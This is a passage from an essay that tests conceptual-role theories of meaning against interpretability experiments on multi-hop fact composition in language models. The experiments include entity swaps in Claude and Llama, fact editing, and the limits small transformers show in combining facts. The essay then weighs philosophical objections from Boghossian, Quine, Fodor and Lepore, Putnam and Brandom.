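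They found the contrast between invented and real second facts surprising and did not explain it, but the four kinds of question suggest an explanation. Two invented facts that the model has learned only separately are like two isolated facts. An invented first fact with a real second fact is like an isolated fact followed by a combined one, because ordinary text must often have required the model to get from a description of Scala to something about Scala. Both the small models and Llama fail in the first case and succeed in the second.

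Too little practice in combining facts may also have contributed to the failure. The 450 practice sets about invented couples contained only 0.5 two-hop facts per single fact, while Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used 7.2.

Llama could also sometimes combine two invented facts if they always appeared in the same training document. But a model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing together can learn to connect Russ with Showing directly, so Llama may have succeeded through this shortcut. Accuracy also rose above zero when both facts were in the prompt, which is an easier task.

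### When the failure goes away

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) studied what kind of pretraining text a model needs in order to combine facts. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, an employer and other attributes, as well as one friend and one enemy. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model on ordinary biographies of everyone and, for some people, also on texts that combined two facts. They then trained the model to answer two-hop questions about three-quarters of the people with such texts, and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the people who appeared only in biographies.

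| Extra texts about the exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, others |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts only, as bare triples | 1% | 1% |
| Two-hop sentences that name the bridge entity | 2% | 2% |
| Two-hop sentences that leave it out | 54% | 1% |
| Two-hop triples that leave it out | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and triples, with and without it | 76% | 1% |

The model had learned the facts. With the first kind of text, it correctly answered 97% of single-hop questions about both groups. A version with a Llama-style design gave similar results.

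Texts that named the bridge entity did not help by themselves. A sentence such as "Zinedine's closest friend, Thierry, was born in May" states both facts together but names Thierry, so the model never has to infer who the friend is. Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis would predict this result. Texts that left out the bridge entity did help, but perhaps only because they contained two-hop facts about the same people as the test, so the model could have memorized some of the answers without combining facts. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the model learned associations about particular people and not a general way of combining facts. Its accuracy on three-hop questions never rose above 2%, which supports this suspicion.

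They conclude that a person must appear in combined contexts during pretraining before a model can reason about that person in two hops. This conclusion is too general because friends and enemies in their data always belong to the same group, so every question about an unexposed person joins two isolated facts. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a model would have no difficulty with an unexposed person in the first hop if the second fact were a combined one.

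Even an isolated fact can serve as the second hop if the training data present it differently. In the symbolic data, a two-hop question has three symbols, and the model forms the bridge entity at the second. In a single fact, the subject comes first. Venuto and Venuto added a second version of each single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved the subject to the second position and the relation to the third. The subject was then in the position where the model forms the bridge entity in a two-hop question. They added no two-hop examples about isolated facts, yet the model eventually answered all the questions that combined two of them.

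This treatment failed when only the isolated facts had the new format, or when the training data contained no two-hop examples. The model seems to need combined facts in the new format to connect the isolated facts with the procedure it has already learned. The treatment succeeded on a small, dense set of 200 entities and 20 relations. With 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy improved but was still not perfect by the end of training, and giving the new format to only some of the isolated facts had no effect.

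Venuto and Venuto also describe Lin and colleagues' identity bridge, a method that teaches a model to map each bridge entity to itself. It let a model answer two-hop questions without two-hop training, but Lin and colleagues attribute this to a direct route from the subject to the answer. When Venuto and Venuto tried a version of it on their more complicated data, accuracy was zero. They take this as a sign that their placeholder works differently. But they measured only the model's answers, and patching the bridge entity would test this better.

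Changing the architecture has so far had wider effects than changing the data. Venuto and Venuto report a 2026 finding by Kohli and colleagues that looped models, which repeat the same layers, can combine isolated facts and can also follow longer chains than those in their training data if they run more repetitions. Fu and colleagues found that these models still have some trouble passing an entity from one repetition to the next.

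### When a stored fact changes

The new-combination test also covers changes of fact, such as a move of the Texas capital to Houston. A model that works like the small transformers would store the fact about the capital twice, with one copy in the lower layers for when the text names Texas and another in the upper layers for when the model has inferred Texas. If an edit reached only the lower copy, the model would answer "Houston" for the capital of Texas and still answer "Austin" for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Wang and colleagues connect such redundant storage with the difficulty of carrying an update through to its consequences. They cite MQuAKE, a collection of multi-hop questions designed in 2023 to assess edits to models, which Liu and colleagues later used.

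The same mechanism implies that some changes should spread more easily than others. Suppose Dallas became part of Oklahoma. An edit that made the model infer Oklahoma from "Dallas" would produce a representation that the upper layers can already use, so the model should name Oklahoma City as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Changing the capital of Texas should be harder, because the upper layers would have to learn a new conclusion. Llama's success with Nadia's favourite language gives some support for the easier case. It had learned a new first fact and could combine it with a second fact it already had, though only about a fifth of the time.

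Edits that change the bridge entity do not always work well. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* reports that edited models answered most questions incorrectly even when the intermediate state resembled the new entity. The edited state may have been too weak, too late, or unlike the states the upper layers had learned to use. Entity patching could help distinguish these explanations. A researcher could replace the edited state for Oklahoma with one from an unedited question about Tulsa and see whether the answer improved.

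A looped model with one set of weights should need only one edit, because the same copy of the fact serves both hops. Zhang and colleagues did not edit any facts after training, so this is still a prediction.

### An entity named and an entity inferred

An ordinary small transformer can get from the name "Oren" to both Pell and Sana, but when it has to infer that Oren is Mira's teacher, it can get only to Pell. It can report that the teacher is Oren, but it can't then use all the facts it has learned about Oren. If a state's inferential role determines its meaning, the model's states for the named Oren and the inferred Oren differ in meaning at least slightly.

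How much the inferred state and the name differ in the conclusions they support depends on the training data. In the data used by Wang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, each entity has 20 facts, and on average one of them is isolated. The inferred state therefore supports about 19 of the 20 conclusions that the name supports, and someone who follows Block in treating similarity as a matter of degree could call the two nearly the same. But the inferred state supports almost none of the name's conclusions for the people whom Karmim and colleagues kept out of combined texts.

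Peacocke's theory might allow for the missing conclusion about Oren's rival, but it is less clear that it would allow for the pattern. The model has learned the fact and makes the same kind of step from other inferred entities, yet it can make this step only if its training included using that fact as a second hop. It passes the new-combination test for new pairs of familiar steps but fails when the second step is new.

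The evidence from Claude suggests that named and inferred states have more in common in a large model. Gurnee and colleagues used the same type of J-lens vector to replace one country with another when the prompt named the country, and one animal with another when the model had to infer the animal. In both cases, the model's conclusions changed to match. The recent models that Greenblatt tested can also combine facts that rarely occur together. But the second facts in these tests are common knowledge, and a model has probably had to use them many times after inferring their subject. Neither result shows what happens with a second fact that appeared only on its own in training.

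The experiments on Llama could answer this if the researchers reversed them, using a real first fact and an invented second one. They could teach a model that the state flower of Texas is now the tulip, using only examples that name Texas, then ask for the flower of the state containing Dallas. The layer-mismatch explanation predicts that the model will answer "tulip" when the question names Texas but not when the model has to infer it. If the model answered "tulip" both times, and replacing its inferred representation of Texas with that of another state removed the answer, then the inferred representation would support a new conclusion that the model had learned only from the name.

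## Whether causal mediation amounts to an inferential role

Getting from the experiments on Texas, France and Oren to the claim that language models have concepts takes an argument with at least three premises:

1. An inner state with the right inferential role is a concept.
2. In some language models, an intermediate state mediates the right transitions, such as those from "the state containing Dallas" to Texas and from Texas to Austin.
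3. Mediating those transitions is having the inferential role.

It follows that those models have concepts, including perhaps a concept of Texas.

The argument is valid only if "right" means the same thing throughout. Experimenters choose transitions that an informed person would make and that end in a short answer they can score. These may not be the transitions a philosopher would call right, which are the ones that give "Texas" its content.

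The claim about mediation also holds only for some states and some conclusions. Swapping one country for another inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually changed the answer to match, but small transformers could not combine their inferred states with facts they had seen only in isolation during training. Most of the philosophical disagreement, however, is about whether such mediation is enough for an inferential role.

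### Two defences of meaning in language models

Piantadosi and Hill defend the general idea that a state gets its meaning from its role. They argue that people understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything that could be one. A stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Something is a stamp roughly because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. In their view, a model that assigns a high probability to stamps being attached to letters for delivery has already acquired part of the concept's role.

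They expect meaning to come in degrees. "Water" was meaningful before anyone knew its chemical composition, and the discovery enriched the concept by connecting it with hydrogen and oxygen.

Piantadosi and Hill do not discuss two-hop circuits. They rely mainly on tasks that models can do and on the geometry of their vectors, such as a text-trained model's recovery of the relations among colours. But two vectors can be close together without either affecting the other. Swaps are better evidence for Piantadosi and Hill's position because they show that one state affects what the model concludes.

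Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, rely much more on studies of models' internal workings. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when one feature unifies many descriptions of a thing, like the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to text in several languages and to images. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it links such features into contingent facts. It has principled understanding when it replaces memorised cases with a compact procedure, like the small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 by, in effect, rotating numbers around a circle.

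Under criteria that some researchers have drawn from conceptual-role semantics, a feature needs more than a correlation with something to represent it. The feature must play a causal role in the relevant behaviour, and there must be evidence that the model uses it to succeed at a task. The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to meet both conditions on the Dallas prompt.

Beckmann and Queloz do not discuss two-hop circuits either, although they cite the research that includes the Dallas graph. In their terms, the Dallas question would require conceptual understanding of Texas and state-of-the-world understanding of two facts. A general ability to chain facts might count as principled understanding. The small transformers that learned to combine facts after long training come close to this, but their procedure fails on isolated facts, so it is less general than the one for modular addition.

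They also draw a weaker conclusion than the argument above does. They claim that features are analogous in function to human concepts, and they describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which vary widely in reliability and jointly produce its output. The two paths from Dallas to Austin, one direct and one through Texas, fit this description. But the direct path doesn't deprive the Texas state of its role, just as remembering that 7 × 8 is 56 doesn't prevent someone from also being able to work it out.

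### Whether a causal step is an inference

Many causal chains pass through an intermediate mental state without being inferences. The smell of chlorine might remind a man of a swimming pool, and the pool of a summer in Austin, but he hasn't inferred anything. An objector could describe Haiku in the same way, saying that "Dallas" activates Texas, which activates "Austin" when the word "capital" is also present.

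A post on the philosophy of perception, *4. Inference and Experience*, describes one way to distinguish inference from a merely causal transition between beliefs. A mind that believes P, and believes that if P then Q, might move "blankly" to believing Q. On a view the post attributes to Frege and others, the thinker infers Q only if they take the premises to support it. The philosopher Paul Boghossian calls this the taking condition. He is interested in "reasoning as a mental action that a person performs", where the person is aware, or can become aware, of why one belief leads to another. The experiments on Haiku provide no evidence of such awareness, and none of the labelled groups in the Dallas graph represents the fact that the premises support the answer.

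The best reply is that the taking condition is hard to state without starting a regress. Lewis Carroll described the problem in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Suppose a woman accepts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, but does not yet accept that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. She could also accept that if the first two claims are true, the conclusion must be true, and still not draw the conclusion. If she then needed to accept another conditional covering all three claims, the same problem would arise again, and so on without end. At some point she has to draw the conclusion without first accepting another premise.

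If taking the premises to support the conclusion is another belief, it faces the same problem. If it means applying a general rule to a particular case, that application also looks like an inference. Crispin Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that treating the process as sub-personal, below the level of anything the person does, would not solve this problem while the taking condition remains. He concludes that philosophers should drop the condition.

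Without it, they need another way to separate inference from association. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) propose that the core of inference is a *bare inferential transition*, in which a rule built into the cognitive system's architecture guides the step from one discursive (roughly sentence-like) representation to another. They argue that this is enough for implicit taking, but that explicit taking requires a *rich inferential transition*, which the thinker is also disposed to endorse.

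A transformer's weights could stop Carroll's regress, since they guide a step without the model having to represent a rule for it. But learned weights may be too much like stored associations to count as rules built into the architecture. The Texas and "say a capital" features both make "Austin" more likely, much as "salt" and "waves" might together bring the sea to mind. It is also unclear whether the model's internal state for Texas is part of anything sentence-like.

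*Non-Inferential Transitions* defends the view that associative links are perfectly symmetric, which suggests a way to tell association from inference. If Texas leads to Austin only by association, Austin should lead to Texas just as readily. Researchers could describe Austin without naming it, ask which state it is in, and compare the effect of swapping the city with the effect of swapping the state when the model is asked for the capital. A difference would be some evidence against mere association, although it could also come from the order of the layers.

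The arithmetic prompt already provides some evidence of this kind, because inserting the same number in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had different effects depending on which intermediate value it replaced. Two independent associations pushing towards a number would not easily explain that. The research on syllogisms that Beckmann and Queloz cite points the other way, since it found that mechanisms that respond to content outweigh a circuit that tracks logical form. The model studied there is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits. But as Piantadosi and Hill note, people's beliefs also influence their formal reasoning, so this influence does not show that the model isn't inferring.

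Harman and Sellars require less of inference than Boghossian does. In *Thought* (1973), Harman treated much of perception as unconscious inference. Sellars's material inferences do not depend on logical form, so the step from Texas to Austin would not need logical form to count as one. In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), Sellars also described behaviour that lies between accidentally fitting a rule and deliberately following one. His example is a bee's dance. The bee does not intend the whole pattern, but it makes each movement because of that movement's place in the pattern, since evolution favoured bees that danced this way. Training may shape a language model similarly, by keeping the steps that improve its predictions.

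*Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* defends an even more permissive account, on which a transition is more or less rational depending on how it exploits regularities in the environment. The step from Texas to Austin would easily qualify, but many processes that few people would call reasoning might qualify too.

The objection therefore depends on which inferences are supposed to make up a conceptual role. It defeats the argument for anyone who accepts Boghossian's condition. It is much less of a problem for Block, who defines roles causally, but he still has to say which causal relations count towards a role.

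### Whether the capital belongs to the meaning of "Texas"

Even if the step from Texas to Austin is an inference, it relies on a contingent fact. Houston was the capital of the Republic of Texas from 1837 to 1839, and "Texas" did not change its meaning when the government moved to Austin. Beckmann and Queloz would classify this connection as state-of-the-world understanding, unlike the connection between "cat" and "mammal". If only connections like the one between "cat" and "mammal" make up a concept, swaps that change which capital a model names are little evidence of whether it has a concept of Texas.

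The usual reply comes from W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). Quine challenged the distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of meaning, and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. He argued that attempts to define analyticity relied on notions just as unclear, such as synonymy. He also argued that we test our beliefs against experience as a group, so we can keep or reject any one of them by adjusting others. If he is right, the objector has no principled way to exclude the fact about Austin.

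Arai and Tsugawa apply this argument to language models. Training text does not mark "all bachelors are unmarried" as a truth about meaning and "brown cows are dangerous" as a claim about the world, and they say that models process both through identical mechanisms. But a model can learn both connections in the same way without giving them the same role. As Piantadosi and Hill insist, we cannot determine what a model's states mean from its training data alone.

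Quine thought some beliefs are more central than others, because giving them up would require more changes elsewhere. Researchers could look for a similar difference in a model by editing one connection and counting how many other conclusions change. Changing the capital of Texas should affect only one of the six conclusions in the table for Texas. If the model came to treat "Texas" as the name of a song, all six should change. This count would measure how central each connection is without requiring a sharp boundary between meaning and fact.

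"Texas" may also be a poor choice, since many philosophers think that few, if any, descriptions are part of a proper name's meaning. A word like "west" would be better. Researchers could tell a model that the invented town of Varn is due west of Osk and ask which way to travel from Varn to Osk. They could then replace the inner state for "west" with one for "north". If the answer changed from "east" to "south", the state would support an inference that many philosophers regard as part of the word's meaning. They could test "mother" similarly, using conclusions about having a child and being older than that child.

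Among the experiments done so far, the arithmetic swaps come closest to such a test, because the result of a sum does not depend on contingent facts such as the history of Texas. However, those swaps used a single prompt, and swaps of number words never worked.

### Whether two thinkers could share a concept

If we accept Quine's reply that nothing distinguishes the inferences that determine a concept from all the others, it is hard to avoid concluding that every inference helps to determine it. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who criticised conceptual-role semantics in *Holism* (1992), argued that no two thinkers would then be likely to share a concept. A historian of Texas and a child who has just learned its name make different inferences about it, so they would have different concepts of Texas. The historian's concept would also change with every new fact they learned.

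Language models would have the same problem. Claude's internal state for Texas and Llama's would be different concepts, and further training could replace either concept with a new one. The argument might still show that these models have concepts, but not that they share any with people.

Block's reply is that communication and psychology can get by with similar roles. Suppose one thinker makes 30 of the 36 two-step inferences in the Texas example and another makes 33, with 28 in common. Together they make 35 different inferences, so the overlap is

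$$\frac{28}{30 + 33 - 28} = \frac{28}{35} = 80\%.$$

Fodor and Lepore would object that this calculation is circular. To count "It borders Mexico" as an inference shared by the two thinkers being compared, we must already assume that both mean the same thing by "borders" and "Mexico". If those concepts are also only similar, it is unclear what the calculation counts.

Work that Piantadosi and Hill cite suggests a way around the difficulty. Researchers aligned word vectors learned from different languages by the overall pattern of relations among the words, then used the alignment to translate between the languages. They did not need to know in advance which words matched, such as the words for Mexico in each language. In principle, researchers could compare the Texas states of two models in the same way.

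Geometry alone would still be weak evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models with different architectures may have similar geometries without being sensitive to the same property of their input. A better test would compare the effects of swaps, counting two states as similar if changing each one altered corresponding conclusions in its model.

Another reply is to select a small core of inferences, as Peacocke does. The historian and the child could then share a concept despite their different beliefs. But the core has to be chosen without relying on the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine rejected. Horwich's version is promising because it selects the regularities that explain the rest of a word's use, whether or not they are analytic. Circuit research could help identify these regularities. If a single connection in a model turned out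 to underlie hundreds of its conclusions about Texas, that would be a reason to count it as part of the core.

Fodor and Lepore also argued that meanings combine in a way that inferential roles do not. The meaning of "brown cow" depends on the meanings of "brown" and "cow". But someone may infer "dangerous" from "brown cow" without inferring it from "brown" or from "cow". So the inferential role of the phrase is not determined by the roles of its parts.

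Arai and Tsugawa respond that this criticism relies on the analytic–synthetic distinction. That seems to misplace the burden, because defenders of conceptual roles, rather than their critics, need the distinction to exclude "dangerous" from the meaning of "brown cow". Their stronger response is that Brandom warned against treating languages as more compositional than they are, and that transformers give a word different vectors in different contexts. Even so, people usually understand a new combination of familiar words at once, and any theory of meaning has to explain how. Small transformers fail to use isolated facts with inferred entities, which suggests that their states combine less freely than words do.

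### What the state refers to

Putnam's Twin Earth could have its own Texas, with a capital called Austin. A model trained on text from Twin Earth could have the same circuits as Claude, but its intermediate state would presumably refer to Twin Earth's Texas. So internal role does not seem to determine reference.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that internal structure establishes even less than this. An AND-gate, an electronic component that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, has the same structure as the rules for the word "and", but its 1s and 0s could represent true and false, high and low voltage, or bright and dim. They conclude that even if a model uses "and" according to those rules, the word expresses conjunction only if the items it joins express propositions, and they deny that a model's outputs do. Similarly,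 one could interpret a circuit that maps Texas to Austin and California to Sacramento as matching keys to lockers.

They also argue that meaningful language requires intentions, at least implicit ones, which models lack. Part of their case is that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment, and that it has no memories of places, only of sequences of tokens. The claim about "bat" fits the initial token vectors much better than the later layers. Arai and Tsugawa and Beckmann and Queloz note that a transformer's representation of "bank" depends on whether the text is about rivers or money. The country swaps, which changed answers about capitals, languages and continents, are also hard to explain if the model stores only sequences of tokens. But the AND-gate argument does not depend on these claims, so it still needs an answer.

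Block can leave the other part of his theory to explain reference. For a language model, the history of the words in its training text might connect those words to what they refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss Mandelkern and Linzen's version of this proposal. Suppose someone reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Her claim is false, but it is still about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. A model might refer to him in the same way.

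Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not referred to the emperor. They also consider a proposal by Cappelen and Dever that a name refers to the main causal source of the information associated with it. This proposal has difficulty with "Muhammad", which may have no dominant source in the training text because millions of people have that name. "Texas" is easier because most uses of the name trace back to one place. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that an effect does not automatically represent its cause, so the proposal also needs an account of how the model's state carries information about Texas. The substitution and many-conclusions tests provide some evidence that it does.

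Harman would include connections with the world in the role. People who have been to Texas write about it, a model learns from their writing, and other people may use its answers to plan a trip to Austin. Models that process images could have a more direct connection. If the same state responded to "the state containing Dallas" and to the outline of Texas on a map, and swapping that state for another changed the conclusions drawn from both, it would have some of the perceptual role that Harman wants.

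Piantadosi and Hill, who treat reference as optional, argue that text can reveal people's conceptual roles because those roles produced it, just as someone can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces them. They also mention AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training didn't include zinc ions, but it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs. These examples make it plausible that a model can learn roles from indirect evidence. They don't settle what its concepts refer to, because the text from the two planets would be identical.

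In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) questions the assumption that a computer could manipulate symbols without any meaning. He argues that even a simple program must identify a symbol as that symbol and register its position among others, which gives it "minimal semantic contents". This may be enough for the program to use a symbol correctly, but it would not make the symbol refer to Texas.

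A related worry is that "Texas" is the researchers' label for the features they found. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares this problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, so an observer needs a magnet to find the difference. Similarly, experiments on a model can only narrow its possible interpretations to those that fit the tests so far. The features labelled "Texas" might equally represent "the state whose capital is Austin".

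More tests can rule out some of these alternatives. Researchers could tell a model that the capital of Texas has moved to Houston and then ask about the state containing Dallas. Features that represent Texas should still lead the model to conclude that the state borders Mexico, while features that represent "the state whose capital is Austin" should no longer apply. Some alternatives will always remain, but Quine argued that the same is true when a linguist translates the speech of an unfamiliar community. Uncertainty about the label is therefore not a special reason to deny that models have concepts. The features also play the same causal role in producing the answer whatever researchers call them.

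### Whether a model can undertake a commitment

For Brandom, even a complete causal description of the model's internal Texas state would leave out what matters most, the norms that settle what a speaker is committed and entitled to say. Someone who claims that a thing is red is committed to its being coloured and can be asked what entitles them to the claim. None of this is true of a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. Brandom rejects theories that reduce such norms to regularities because they cannot distinguish what speakers do from what speakers ought to do. The mediation test cannot draw this distinction either, since a model whose Texas state always led it to name Houston as the capital would pass as well as one that named Austin.

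Arai and Tsugawa look for the missing norms in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers $y_w$ and $y_l$ to a prompt $x$, where $y_w$ is the one they prefer. A reward model then learns to give the preferred answer a higher score $r$, by minimising the average of

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that converts the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is about 1.31. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour.

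Arai and Tsugawa interpret negative feedback as a sanction, a concept important to Brandom's account of norms. They hold that what a model ought to say depends on its interactions with people, and that truth in these conversations is a matter of consensus.

A rater may prefer a fluent mistake to an awkward truth, so the preference does not establish that the model is entitled to its answer. Raters also judge only the answer, so a model that reaches "Austin" by a shortcut receives the same reward as one that infers Texas first. Even if this feedback imposes genuine norms, they apply to what the model says and not to the internal state that represents Texas.

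Beckmann and Queloz discuss another source of norms that could apply to inner states. On some theories, a state has the function of representing something if a selection process favoured it for doing so, and training may be such a process. If a feature has the function of representing Texas, its activation in response to a description of Oklahoma is a mistake, whether or not anyone notices. This would allow inner states to be correct or incorrect, but it would not give the model commitments to other people.

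Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge several tensions with Brandom's theory. Brandom reserves concepts for rational beings that can give and ask for reasons, and it is unclear whether language models qualify. He also starts from whole propositions, while a transformer processes continuous vectors. Finally, his version of inferentialism allows perception to contribute to meaning, and a model trained only on text lacks that contribution.

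An experiment relevant to Brandom's view would test how a model defends and revises its claims in conversation. Someone could ask it why Austin is the answer, then tell it that Dallas has become part of Oklahoma and see whether it withdraws the claim. The reason it gives might not describe what happened inside it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but it had used parallel mechanisms that estimate the size of the sum and work out its last digit. Boghossian would have reason to doubt that such a model knows why it reached its conclusion. The mismatch might matter less to Brandom, because a speaker who can justify a claim on request may be entitled to it even if the justification was not its cause.

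### Which versions of the theory accept the evidence

The verdicts below come from applying each theory to experiments its author did not discuss. They concern the best-tested states, such as those for countries in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Version of the theory | Does it accept the evidence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Block's causal roles inside the thinker | Yes, for a partial role | Swaps show that the state affects several conclusions, and a separate part of the theory deals with reference. |
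| Piantadosi and Hill's version, in which meaning comes in degrees | Yes | Some of the right relations are enough for some meaning, and further relations enrich it. |
| Harman's roles that extend into the world | In part | Unconscious steps can be inferences, but the swaps do not test links with perception and action. |
| Holism, as in Rapaport | Yes, but not for a concept that people share | The state has a role in the model's whole system, which differs from any person's. |
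| Field's conditional probabilities | Undecided | The experiments measure the probability of the next token, not confidence that a claim is true. |
| Peacocke's possession conditions | Not yet | Knowing a capital is probably not required for the concept, and researchers have not tested the inferences that might be. |
| Roles made up only of inferences that meet Boghossian's taking condition | No | Nothing in the experiments shows that the model takes its premises to support its conclusion. |
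| Brandom's commitments and entitlements | No | Causal steps inside a model do not show that it has undertaken a commitment or can justify one. |
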